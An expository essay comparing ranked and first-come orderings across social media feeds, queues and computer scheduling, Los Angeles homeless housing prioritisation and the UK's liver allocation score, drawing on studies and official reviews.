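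In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users how much they cared about each of 19 values from a standard list, such as tradition, caring for others and personal achievement. They then used a language model to classify the values expressed in each post in the users' feeds. For each user, they correlated two rankings of the values, one by how much the user cared about them and one by how often they appeared in the feed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

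For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. Among those posts, the ranking was on average more likely to put the ones that matched people's values less in the "For You" feed, with a correlation of −0.15. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

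Replies may explain this. In the study, the posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to matched poorly, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), puts this more broadly, reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. Replies made up less than 7 percent of the reactions, but with a weight of up to 27 they can count for more than all the likes. Someone who replies to tell a stranger he is wrong may therefore get more posts like the stranger's. Epstein and colleagues describe this as a possible mechanism that still needs a causal test, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people.

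Ranking by what people say they want has its own drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets in their study that way, the result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mostly because it included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

### Why switching back did not undo the change

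After three months of newest-first feeds in the 2020 experiment, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in how polarized people were on the issues, how they felt about the other party, or how much they knew about politics. These results don't support many people's hope that bringing back newest-first would calm politics.

This result may mean that ranking doesn't affect people's opinions, or that it affects them when they first use it and the effect then lasts. Gauthier and colleagues tested the second possibility with 4,965 active American users of X. At the start, 76 percent used the ranked feed, the default, and 24 percent had chosen newest-first. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. As a result, some newest-first users switched to ranking while similar users stayed on newest-first, and some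 ranked-feed users switched to newest-first while similar users stayed on ranking.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
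| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

None of the differences in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. All of those in the middle column are, except the one for following activists, which narrowly misses the usual threshold. The lack of an effect from switching ranking off isn't due to a small sample, because that comparison includes 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 in the other.

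Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The ranked feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and some people start following conservative activists as a result. If they later return to newest-first, that feed still sorts posts by time, but it now includes posts from the accounts they added. The researchers could check this because the browser extension recorded both feeds, whichever one a person was using. After seven weeks, the newest-first feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed with newest-first.

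The study didn't follow anyone who switched ranking on and then off again. The people who switched it off had already been using it before the study began, and nobody knows what their opinions were before they first used it. People who started on newest-first were also older, had more education and used X more for serious news than those who started with ranking. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose newest-first may differ in ways the survey missed, such as how much they want to control what they see. The 60 percent figure is better evidence because it comes from comparing people who all started on newest-first and whom the researchers assigned at random.

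In the experiment, switching on ranking had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party, or their wellbeing. Leaving a platform altogether may do more. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. A move towards conservative opinions isn't a harm in itself, and a platform with a different owner might push people the other way. But users of newest-first lost a feed that left the choice of political accounts to them. They could probably recover it only by going through the accounts they follow and removing the ones that ranking had introduced, which few people are likely to do.

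Publishers may change back more easily than readers, because editors write new headlines every day, while a reader can follow an account once and never reconsider it. In Shen's data, newspapers' online headlines became less slanted soon after Facebook announced that it had changed what its ranking rewarded.

But publishers respond to what most of their audience sees, and the experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people at a time. Participants who got newest-first in 2020 were still reading posts by people who wrote for ranked feeds, and their friends were still sharing what ranking had shown them. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if Facebook restored newest-first for everyone. Laws that require platforms to offer a non-personalized feed as an option are limited by the same problem. If three-quarters of users stay on the ranked default, as they did in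 Gauthier and colleagues' sample, anyone who wants a large audience still has a reason to write for the ranked feed.

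## Queues when ranked order replaces first come, first served

Losing a place in a queue does more harm than dropping down a feed, where a post is still there for anyone who scrolls far enough. A receptionist or doctor can see only one person at a time, and an empty flat can go to only one applicant, so moving somebody forward makes somebody else wait.

### What order of arrival guarantees

First come, first served guarantees that nobody who arrives later will start being served before someone who is already waiting. The wait may still be long, but the number of people ahead of each person can only fall. Staff need no personal details to apply the rule, and the people in line can see anyone break it. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) describes how unwritten rules keep queues stable without any help from the law. Scholars usually attribute such order to close-knit groups that can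 punish offenders, so it is puzzling to find it in queues, where people are often strangers.

Serving people in order of arrival also makes waits more equal. In 1962 the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved that the average wait is the same whatever order a service takes people in, but that the variance, which measures how widely waits spread around the average, is smallest in order of arrival. *The general N server finite queue* (Kapadia, 1971) lists his conditions: no server sits idle while someone is waiting, the queue keeps emptying from time to time, and arrivals and service times are independent of each other. The result also covers only orders that ignore how long each case will take.

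Among rules that ignore the length of calls, answering in order of arrival keeps callers' waits closest together. Suppose one caller rings at 9:00 and another at 9:05, and the receptionist becomes free at 9:10 and 9:20. They wait 10 and 15 minutes if she answers in order of arrival, and 20 and 5 if she reverses the order. The total is 25 minutes either way, but the reverse order spreads the waits further apart. Any queue that departs from order of arrival contains a pair like this, and putting the pair back in order narrows the spread. The swap doesn't change the total because a receptionist who ignores the length of calls will, on average, become free at the same times whichever caller she picks. *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time* (2011) proves that taking the latest arrival first gives the largest variance.

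### Shortest first and the case that never starts

Kingman's theorem does not apply to the clinic's software because the software takes the length of calls into account. Suppose six people are waiting when an office opens. The first needs 60 minutes, and the other five need 10 minutes each.

| Order | Long case waits | Short cases wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0 minutes | 60 to 100 minutes | 66.7 minutes |
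| Shortest first | 50 minutes | 0 to 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

Each short case waits 60 minutes less and the long one waits 50 minutes more, which many people would think a good trade. Now suppose that a new 10-minute case then arrives every 10 minutes. A short case is always waiting, so the office never starts the long one. Each new arrival waits 40 minutes, compared with 100 in order of arrival. If the office averages the waits of finished cases only, the average never includes the long case.

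Computer scientists call this starvation. In the example, it happens because the short cases fill all of the office's time. If they arrived every 12 minutes instead, the office would work off its backlog and reach the long case after 250 minutes, so the person who came first would still wait more than four hours.

Starvation has proved rarer on computers than engineers feared. Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues, in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, modified a web server to prioritize requests with the least data left to send. When the server was busy, the average response over a local network became three to eight times faster. Only the very largest request got slower, by a factor of 1.2. The benefit was smaller over long-distance connections, where much of the delay comes from the network. Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, studied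 the same policy mathematically and called the unfairness to large jobs "surprisingly small". Both studies compare this policy with a server that divides its capacity equally among requests, not with first come, first served.

Job sizes explain much of this. Most files on a web server are small and a few are enormous, so the small ones add up to very little work, and serving them first barely delays the big ones. First come, first served does badly here because every job behind an enormous one has to wait for it. In a simulation with many quick jobs and a few very slow ones, *The Convoy Effect* (2026) found that shortest first greatly reduced the average time jobs spent in the system, and that the longest times improved most visibly.

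But the result reverses when job sizes vary less. In *SPLIT*, Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf (2026) summarize known results on extremely long waits at a single server. If enormous jobs are common enough, giving priority to the shortest jobs makes such waits as rare as possible. If very large jobs are extremely rare, the same policy is the worst for long waits, and first come, first served is close to the best. Li and colleagues prove that with several servers and enormous jobs, the best policy gives large jobs some priority. If there is enough spare capacity, one server can take the largest job first while the others take the shortest.

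A clinic's calls probably vary much less than files do, so the reassuring results from web servers may not apply to it. A server can also pause a large file and resume it later, which a receptionist can't easily do with a patient. Even on computers, *PSBS* (2014) calls starvation rare in practice but "nevertheless worrying". It describes a remedy in which the scheduler simulates a server that shares its time equally among all jobs, then runs the real jobs in the order they would finish in the simulation. Every job eventually finishes in the simulation, so every job eventually gets its turn. This guarantee depends on knowing job sizes and can fail when the estimates are wrong.

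### How people judge a queue

People care about the order of a queue as well as how long they wait. In 1987 the queueing researcher Richard Larson argued that whether a queue seems fair is central to how people experience waiting. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the burger chain Wendy's used a single winding line in all its restaurants because its founder disliked losing his place.

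Rafaeli, Barron and Haber (2002), in *The Effects of Queue Structure on Attitudes*, tested this with students in Israel who were waiting to take part in a paid experiment. Each student spent about 12 minutes moving an icon through a queue on a screen. Each saw either one line leading to six clerks or six separate lines. The researchers left out 12 students who didn't feel they had really been waiting, and analysed the other 134.

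Students in the single line rated its fairness at 6.10 out of 7, compared with 4.58 in the separate lines, although the single line took seven seconds longer on average. In the separate lines, students who saw a later arrival reach a clerk first gave a rating of 4.14, but those whom nobody had overtaken gave only 4.99. So the possibility of being overtaken seems to have bothered people even when it didn't happen.

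The experiment compared two ways of lining up, neither of which ranked people by need or by the length of their case. But it does suggest that an office can lose people's trust by reordering its queue, even if the new order harms hardly anyone. However, Zhou and Soman (2008) argue in *Consumers' waiting in queues* that people care about more than whether staff keep to the order of arrival. They point out that someone who arrives just after a large group waits longer than average even though nobody has broken the rule.

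People also accept some exceptions to first come, first served. According to the MIT slides, shoppers consider supermarket express lanes fair as long as everyone keeps to the purchase limit. An express lane is a kind of shortest-first rule, and any customer can check that it is being followed by counting the items in a basket. Patients on hold have no similar way to check the clinic software's estimate of how long somebody else's call will take.

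### Research computers, where order of arrival did worst

Some of the clearest evidence against first come, first served comes from research computing. In *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied how the UK should share out time on its research computers. They couldn't get usable records from British facilities in time, so they used records from Anvil, a supercomputer at Purdue University in the United States. Anvil was rarely crowded in the months those records covered, so they tested different rules on an artificial, busier workload of similar jobs.

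In the table, slowdown is the time from submitting a job to getting the result, divided by the job's running time, so a job that waits an hour and runs for an hour has a slowdown of 2. The account gap is the difference in slowdown between the worst-treated and best-treated accounts. The benchmark uses advance information about every job, which no real scheduler has.

| Rule | Average wait (minutes) | Average slowdown | Account gap | Capacity used |
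|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 112.7 | 4.11 | 102.1 | 75.5% |
| Priority by job size | 81.1 | 1.86 | 17.4 | 73.7% |
| Tuned mix of priorities | 82.8 | 2.05 | 24.1 | 73.7% |
| Benchmark with full information | 83.5 | 1.76 | 17.4 | 76.6% |

First come, first served had the longest waits and by far the largest gap between accounts. Its only advantage over the practical alternatives was keeping slightly more of the machine busy. The benchmark can have a slightly longer average wait than another method because it minimizes a weighted measure of delay and the software found only a near-optimal schedule. Operators could get most of the improvement over first come, first served from a simple rule that prioritizes jobs by size, and Zachariadis and colleagues recommend tuning existing schedulers before replacing them.

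First come, first served treats jobs equally but favours people who submit many of them, just as a newest-first feed favours people who post often. In the Anvil records, a few accounts submitted a disproportionate share of the jobs. A researcher with one five-minute job may have to wait behind a colleague's enormous batch. If she waits two hours, her job's slowdown is 25, while a ten-hour job with the same wait has a slowdown of only 1.2. Measuring fairness by slowdown therefore favours rules that help short jobs, which explains some of the gap in the table. But the average wait in minutes also fell by more than a quarter.

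These figures come from one artificial period of heavy use, so they are a rough guide to how large the differences might be. On the real Anvil records, where jobs used only about a quarter of the machine, the average wait was 4.4 minutes under first come, first served and 2.3 minutes under priority by size. Ranking jobs by the wrong attribute can do more harm than not ranking them. Priority by service tier, a grade the researchers inferred from how much each account used the machine, led to an average wait of 5.3 minutes and a larger gap between accounts than either of the other rules.

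Another of their tests shows that the average wait can be a poor objective for a queue. They gave 500 jobs deadlines and values. First come, first served finished 341 of them on time, with an average wait of 557 minutes. The schedule with full advance information could let jobs with distant deadlines wait, so it finished all 500 on time despite an average wait of 1,055 minutes.

### Who gets there first

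First come, first served ignores who people are once they have joined the line, but some people find it much easier to join early. *Proposing, never assigning* (Benslama, 2026) describes how physicists sign up for shifts to run particle detectors. The good shifts go within minutes after booking opens, and people asleep in another time zone miss them every time. Bots can also take first place when booking is online.

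Many English general practices released the day's appointments when their telephone lines opened at eight in the morning, which favoured patients who were free to keep redialling and not too ill to do so. An online form that staff sort by urgency can remove this advantage, since a patient who writes at ten can still go ahead of one who wrote at eight. But the practice then has to ask for medical details it didn't need when it served callers in order, and staff may give too low a priority to patients who struggle to describe their symptoms in writing.

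Benslama's alternative for the physicists asks each person to rank the shifts they would take. Software repeatedly picks the institution furthest behind on its quota and offers its members the highest-ranked shift available. Members can decline, and a separate program checks that the software followed the rules. Benslama chose a method that the organizers can explain to any member over one that finds the best possible result. In tests on an invented collaboration of 48 institutions, the method filled at least 70 of the 72 places in each period. It hasn't yet been used with real physicists, who might exaggerate their preferences or ignore the offers.

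### Homeless housing in Los Angeles

American homeless services used to work mostly on a first-come, first-served basis or like a lottery, according to Stern (2024) in *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing*. A housing specialist quoted in KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing* says the older approach in Los Angeles favoured whoever could best navigate the bureaucracy. In 2012 the federal housing department told local agencies to assess everyone in a standard way and help the most vulnerable first. A year later Los Angeles adopted the VI-SPDAT, a survey that turned a few dozen answers into a score out of 17. People with higher scores were placed higher on the list for permanent housing with support services. More than one in four of the roughly 400 regional homelessness bodies in the United States reported using the survey, according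 to *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023).

People can join a waiting list without describing the worst things that have happened to them. The survey asked about drug use, sexual trauma and domestic violence, sometimes at a caseworker's first meeting with a client. Many people didn't know how the agency would use their answers and were afraid to be honest. Stern describes a man who had scored 6, below the 8 needed for priority. A more patient interviewer put him at ease, and he told her about his military service and other parts of his past. His score rose to 16, and he soon had a home.

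The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) reported that Black and Latino people received lower priority scores. Researchers at the University of Southern California compared scores with later records of emergency visits, psychiatric holds, jail and deaths. They found that Black clients were 6 percent more likely than white clients to get a score that understated their risk, and Latino clients 3 percent more likely. The older approach may have been at least as unfair, but it produced no scores that researchers could check against the records.

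The score also created something like starvation. Stern reports that about 17,000 people were waiting for supportive housing in Los Angeles County, which needed about four more places for every one available. Someone with a low score could therefore wait indefinitely while people in worse condition kept arriving. That person moved up by getting worse, rather than by waiting as in a queue. Reba Stevens, who was homeless for 21 years and later advised the researchers, said "you got to be broke down and shattered for me to help you." She thinks that help at 19, when her score would have been low, might have spared her two decades of suffering. But housing people like her earlier would leave fewer places for those at immediate risk of dying. Doctors face a similar dilemma when they rank patients for donor livers.

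Los Angeles has since brought back part of the queue. Under the Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), the score is mainly a threshold. Among adults who score 8 or more, or whom staff put forward after discussing their case, priority can depend on how long they have been homeless or enrolled in a programme. When a new building opens, the agency invites about twice as many applicants as there are flats, and applications are processed in the order they arrive. Nearly all applicants now also need to have their identity documents ready, which may again favour people who are good at dealing with offices.

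The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reports that the city council later voted unanimously for a plan to make the scoring fairer. The university researchers proposed a replacement that drops questions that don't help predict harm, and they tried to make it equally accurate for different racial groups.

None of these changes adds housing. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) counted 27,994 placements in permanent housing of all kinds in 2024. On June 11, 2026, however, the federal housing department announced that it would suspend all its funding for the agency and the region's homeless services. LAist reports that the agency's new budget is 40 percent smaller than the previous year's $829 million, partly because the county is moving its money elsewhere. It also reports that the number of people living outdoors in the city rose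 by 7.9 percent between early 2025 and 2026.

In October 2020, Seattle and the surrounding King County went further and stopped using the survey to set priorities. They initially ranked people by medical risk from COVID-19. Since April 2023, they have given priority to those who report the longest current period of homelessness. *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a presentation by the King County Regional Homelessness Authority, lists problems with that rule too: it relies on people's own reports, isn't equitable, and poorly reflects other risk factors, such as age.

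## Donor livers in the UK after a benefit score replaced centre rotas

On 1 April 2023, 815 people in the UK were waiting for a liver from a deceased donor, and another 1,148 joined the list over the next twelve months. Only 884 of them received one in that time, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Until 2018, each liver usually went first to a hospital, where doctors chose which of their patients should have it. A national formula now chooses the patient for many livers. Since the change, fewer people have died waiting, but patients aged 25 to 49 have become less likely to get a transplant within a year.

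### From zones and rotas to a national list

The formula applies to livers from brain-dead donors. Before 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, offered each of these livers first to a few priority groups, such as patients who would die very soon without a transplant, and then to the transplant centre whose zone included the donor's hospital. If that centre declined, NHS Blood and Transplant offered the liver to the other centres in rota order. The centre that accepted the liver chose the patient.

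The new scheme kept the priority groups, but for most other adults it replaced the zones and the rota with a single national list. NHS Blood and Transplant ranks the patients who have a compatible blood group and weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor, then offers the liver to the top-ranked patient by name. The centre can decline on that patient's behalf, but it can't accept the liver and give it to another patient. If the named offers fail, the liver goes onto a fast track, where centres again choose the patient. In the year to March 2025, about a quarter of these adults' transplants from brain-dead donors came through the fast track.

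The ranking uses the Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper, defines as a difference between two estimates:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The score is a number of days. Both estimates come from statistical models built from past patients' records. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy document, lists their inputs as 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease and blood test results, and six about the donor. Because the score depends partly on the donor, a patient can be first in line for one liver and third for the next.

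The working group behind the score began in 2013, aiming to minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joins it. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which ranking patients by the difference between survival after a transplant and survival on the list did better than ranking by either one alone.

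### Why a five-year limit works against younger patients

The score counts at most five years of life after a transplant. In a hypothetical case, a woman of 65 would live one year without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a woman of 30 would live three years without and 35 with. A transplant would give the older woman 11 more years and the younger woman 32. But with survival after the transplant capped at five years, the older woman scores four years and the younger woman two, so the older woman gets the liver.

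Raising the limit to ten years wouldn't change this, because the older woman would score nine and the younger seven. The younger woman would score higher only if the limit were longer than 14 years.

A good argument for treating the older woman first is that the younger one can wait. If another liver arrives within three years, both may live. But other patients with higher scores keep joining the list, so the younger woman may have to get much sicker before her turn comes. She is in much the same position as the caller with the long call on a busy morning.

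The effect is large in real patients. The table shows the score's median predictions for people with chronic liver disease. These are based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, and on synthetic data made to resemble them.

| Median, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
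| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Five years is 1,826 days, so both groups come close to the maximum after a transplant. Whatever decades the younger patients might live after that cannot appear in the second row. Nearly all of the difference in the scores therefore comes from the first row. (The third row isn't exactly the second minus the first, because medians don't subtract neatly.)

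The two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. The median UKELD, a British measure of the severity of liver disease, was 56 in both, and the American and European equivalents also matched. Yet some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients needed a score above 60. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not give priority by age.

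Extending the limit would be difficult because there is little data on how long people survive without a new liver beyond about two and a half years. By then, most patients have had a transplant, died or left the list. The records are also biased. NHS Blood and Transplant explains that doctors generally gave livers to the patients in most need between 2006 and 2016, so people tended to drop out of the data when their risk of dying was high. A model that ignored this would underestimate the risk of waiting. The statisticians corrected for it in the original model by giving more weight to some of the patients who remained, but this left wide margins of error.

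### Fewer deaths and a different share-out

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that patients survived longer after joining it. The longest follow-up is NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025. Of the adults who joined the list in each of the three years before March 2017, 10 to 11 percent died or left it within a year because their condition had worsened. For those who joined after the change, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, and was highest for the year that began in March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted transplants.

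Together, deaths and removals for worsening illness fell from 10.9 to 8.6 percent of patients. At the old rate, about 150 more of the 6,238 patients in the later group would have died or become too ill to stay on the list. Other changes in treatment may account for some of this improvement, since the review compares two periods rather than two groups treated at the same time. The gap is narrower two years after joining the list, by which point 12.9 percent had died or been removed for worsening illness under the old scheme and 11.1 percent under the new one. Under the new scheme, more people are still waiting after the first year, and some of them die in the second.

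The review also charts the results by age and quarter. Adding up the quarters gives the following percentages for the first year after joining the list.

| Age | Got a transplant, before | Got a transplant, after | Died or left through worsening illness, before | Died or left through worsening illness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–24 | 61 | 60 | 8 | 4 |
| 25–39 | 63 | 53 | 6 | 8 |
| 40–49 | 69 | 53 | 10 | 8 |
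| 50–59 | 67 | 65 | 11 | 9 |
| 60 and over | 69 | 73 | 14 | 9 |

Under the old scheme, patients of different ages had similar chances of a transplant, but the oldest were more than twice as likely to die or deteriorate as those aged 25 to 39. Under the new scheme, the risks are much closer, but the chances of a transplant differ by 20 percentage points. People who want to prevent as many deaths as possible this year have reason to prefer the new scheme, while those who think a 30-year-old loses more by dying than a 70-year-old have reason to prefer the old one.

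The overall transplant rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, so a general shortage of livers explains little of the drop among people aged 25 to 49. The rise in deaths and deterioration among those aged 25 to 39 is less certain, because only about 300 of them joined the list in the earlier period and a two-point difference in a group that small could be chance. But a longer wait can also mean more months too ill to work or look after children, which the table doesn't measure.

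### Livers that stayed under centre choice

The formula doesn't apply to livers from donors who die when their heart stops, without first meeting the criteria for brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant still offers these livers to the local centre first, and the centre still chooses the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant puts their chance of failure at about twice the usual level.

Doctors went on choosing the patients for these livers while the formula took over for the others, so they look like a natural comparison group. The table shows the percentage of each kind of liver that went to each age group, among adults outside the most urgent category.

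| Recipient's age | Brain-dead donors, year to March 2018 | Brain-dead donors, year to March 2025 | Circulatory-death donors, year to March 2018 | Circulatory-death donors, year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 31 |
| 50–59 | 33 | 29 | 41 | 35 |
| 60 and over | 33 | 41 | 39 | 34 |

The two kinds of liver showed opposite trends. The simplest explanation is that doctors gave more of the livers they still controlled to younger patients who kept missing out under the score. If so, the formula also changed who received circulatory-death livers, so those transplants can't be used to infer what would have happened without it. These transplants also increased from 186 to 310 a year, which probably changed the mix of patients who were willing or able to have one.

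People under 50 received 31 percent of livers from brain-death and circulatory-death donors combined in the last year of the old scheme, and 30 percent in the year to March 2025. However, the proportion of their transplants that used a circulatory-death liver rose from 15 to 44 percent, compared with a rise from 26 to 38 percent among people of 60 and over. The median wait for a circulatory-death liver among patients of all ages rose from about 42 days to 134.

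Zones had kept most livers close to where the donor died, and the short journeys may well have been an unstated benefit. In the last year of the old scheme, 74 percent of transplants from brain-dead donors in these adults took place in the local zone, and a year later only 22 percent did. After allowing for differences between donors, Mehew and colleagues found that the odds of an offered liver from a brain-dead donor going unused rose by 24 percent under the new scheme. But the odds rose by 27 percent for circulatory-death livers, whose offering rules had stayed the same, so the new scheme probably wasn't the cause. (Both increases are on the edge of statistical significance.) The official review found no significant change in survival one year after a transplant for either kind of liver. These results don't show that losing the short journeys did any harm.

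### Patients with liver cancer

In the scheme's first year, people with primary liver cancer made up about 20 percent of the adults joining the list for a non-urgent transplant but received 59 of the 1,645 offers to named patients, or less than 4 percent. The committee monitoring the scheme noticed this disparity, and in November 2019 NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers agreed to set up a group to re-examine the estimates behind the score.

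The group found that the curve predicting how long patients would survive without a transplant depended heavily on which year's patients the statisticians used as the starting point. They had chosen the earliest year, 2009 for cancer, and had treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in that year. Data beyond two years were especially scarce for cancer patients. If the curve overestimated how long these patients would survive without a transplant, the score would understate how much they would benefit from one.

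The group recalculated the estimates with records up to 2016 and used the most recent patients as the starting point. It also replaced the poorly supported curve with one based partly on other registries. The new estimates came into use on 4 October 2022. Over the following year, cancer patients received 111 of 1,207 named offers (about 9 percent), but their share fell back to 6 percent in the latest period. That is still well below their share of new patients, about 17 percent. A lower share could be right if cancer patients benefit less from these livers, so the correction can't be judged by whether the two shares are equal.

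Doctors had already made up for much of the shortfall. Between the last year of the old scheme and the first year of the new one, the number of cancer patients who received a liver from a brain-dead donor fell from 104 to 72, while the number who received one from a circulatory-death donor rose from 52 to 83. The total went from 156 to 155, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed that more cancer patients were getting the riskier kind of liver.

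The 2022 update didn't reverse the shift between age groups. People aged 60 and over received 39 percent of the livers from brain-dead donors in the year to March 2022 and 41 percent in the year to March 2025.

### One liver in ten at random

Some patients need a transplant for rarer conditions, known as variant syndromes, that can make them very ill without raising the blood results that predict an early death. A score based on five-year survival could leave such patients waiting indefinitely, so the designers kept them out of it. When a liver reaches the non-urgent adult stage, the software first picks a list at random, with a 90 percent chance of the main list, ranked by score, and a 10 percent chance of the variant syndrome list, ranked by waiting time. The 10 percent reflects these patients' share of new registrations, and the policy requires regular reviews of the figure.

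A lottery decides which list a liver goes to, and within the smaller list the patient who has waited longest goes first. Of the 4,910 livers that entered the draw outside the first wave of the pandemic, 491 went to the smaller list, the intended 10 percent. Surgeons transplanted 209 of these into patients on that list. Centres declined offers for these patients more often than offers for others, and the weight limits are tighter, since a patient must weigh within 10 kilograms of the donor.

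The reserved share has kept transplants available to this group, but their waits have been long. Among variant syndrome patients who received a liver from a brain-dead donor, the median wait was 187 days in the last year of the old scheme and 296 in the first year of the new one. It reached 570 in the year to March 2023 and fell to about 295 two years later. For patients with chronic liver disease on the main list, the median fell from 65 days to 30 and was 41 in the year to March 2025. The variant syndrome figures come from 21 to 59 patients a year, so they vary widely from year to year. They also leave out anyone who was still waiting or had died.

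### How far the old scheme was already optimizing

The zones and the rota were simple rules that assigned each liver to a centre by the location of the donor's hospital and by whose turn it was. The centre's doctors then tried to choose well among their patients. NHS Blood and Transplant says that where centres still choose, most give the liver to the patient with the greatest need, while also considering factors such as the patient's age and size, the donor's history and how long the liver will be without a blood supply. That is a kind of optimizing, though nobody had written down exactly what the doctors were trying to maximize or how much each consideration should count. In 2018, a single formula, which is an optimizer, replaced both the simple rule for choosing a centre and the seven centres' separate judgements about which patient to choose.

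If the doctors had looked only at the risk of an early death, we would expect them to have favoured older patients strongly, but they favoured them only a little. They may have been quietly allowing for the decades a young patient had ahead, or they may have relied on measures of severity that leave out age. In the second case, younger patients had equal chances because the old method ignored age. The old records can't separate the two explanations, because they show who received each liver but not why.

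The old scheme also had faults that the age figures don't show, including unequal waits. In the scheme's last year, the median wait among patients who received a liver from a brain-dead donor ranged from 42 days in Edinburgh to 125 at King's College Hospital in London. The national list was partly meant to make access more equal, but in the year to March 2025 the median still ranged from 27 days in Cambridge to 95 in Birmingham. Differences in the patients each centre treats and the livers it accepts may explain part of the variation.

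Long survival was one of the working group's two explicit goals, but the group adopted a proxy that counts survival only up to five years. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks most non-urgent adults by the score, and the patient's age is still the first input listed.

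## Rotation, lotteries and independent decisions

In many institutions, as in the old UK liver scheme, the result depends partly on whose turn it is, who happens to decide or how a draw comes out. An optimizer with a fixed objective usually gives the same answer to the same question, so it removes much of this variation. The variation is often a defect, as managers tend to see it, but it can also share out work, give people another chance, make cheating harder and let researchers see what effects a decision has.

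### Equal shares of the work

Taking turns divides work evenly without anyone having to measure it. A simple example is computer memory, which holds pages of data in a few fast slots. When a program needs a page that isn't there, the computer loads it and discards another to make room. A rule called "first in, first out" discards the page that has been in memory longest. Another, called "least recently used", discards the page that has gone unused longest, on the assumption that the program is unlikely to need it soon.

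*Fairness in the k-Server Problem* (Daneshvaramoli, Karisani and colleagues, 2025) compares how these rules divide the loading among the slots. First in, first out goes through the slots in a fixed cycle, so the number of loads per slot never differs by more than one. Least recently used doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a computer has three slots and a program repeatedly asks for pages A, 1, 2, B, 1 and 2, in that order. Pages 1 and 2 have always been used recently, so they stay where they are while A and B keep replacing each other in the remaining slot. After three rounds, that slot has been loaded six times and the others once each.

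First in, first out would spread the loads equally in this example, with four per slot. But it would take 12 loads in total instead of eight, because the rule keeps discarding pages 1 and 2 just before the program needs them again.

Nobody minds if a memory slot is overworked, but the same mathematics covers repair vans. In the general problem, customers call from different places, one of k vans has to go to each, and the dispatcher wants to keep the total distance low. (Memory is the special case in which every journey is equally long.) Daneshvaramoli and colleagues call a schedule (α, β)-fair if no van's distance is more than

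α × (total distance / k) + β

The fraction is an equal share, α is the multiple of that share a van may drive, and β is a fixed allowance on top. Perfect equality means α = 1 and β = 0. With ten vans, α = 10 would let one van do all the driving, so a useful guarantee needs an α well below the number of vans. First in, first out achieves α = 1 and β = 1. Least recently used can't guarantee any α well below the number of slots unless β grows with the total.

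They also prove that a dispatcher who knows all the calls in advance can start from the schedule with the least total driving and make the vans' shares nearly equal with little extra distance. The dispatcher has the vans with the most and least driving swap places at a chosen moment and take over each other's remaining calls. Suppose two vans would drive 900 and 100 kilometres in a month, in a town 20 kilometres across. If they swap when each has driven half its distance, both finish near 500 kilometres. One well-timed swap adds at most 40 kilometres to the total, whether the schedule covers a month or a year. With more vans, the dispatcher repeats the step. The limit on the extra distance depends on the number of vans, the size of the area and how equal the shares must be, but not on the number of calls.

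A dispatcher who can't see the future can randomly reassign the vans' roles from time to time. Given enough work, the vans' shares of the driving will very probably be close to equal, and the extra driving will be tiny compared with the total. A single shuffle at the start would give every van the same expected distance, but one van might still do nearly all the driving.

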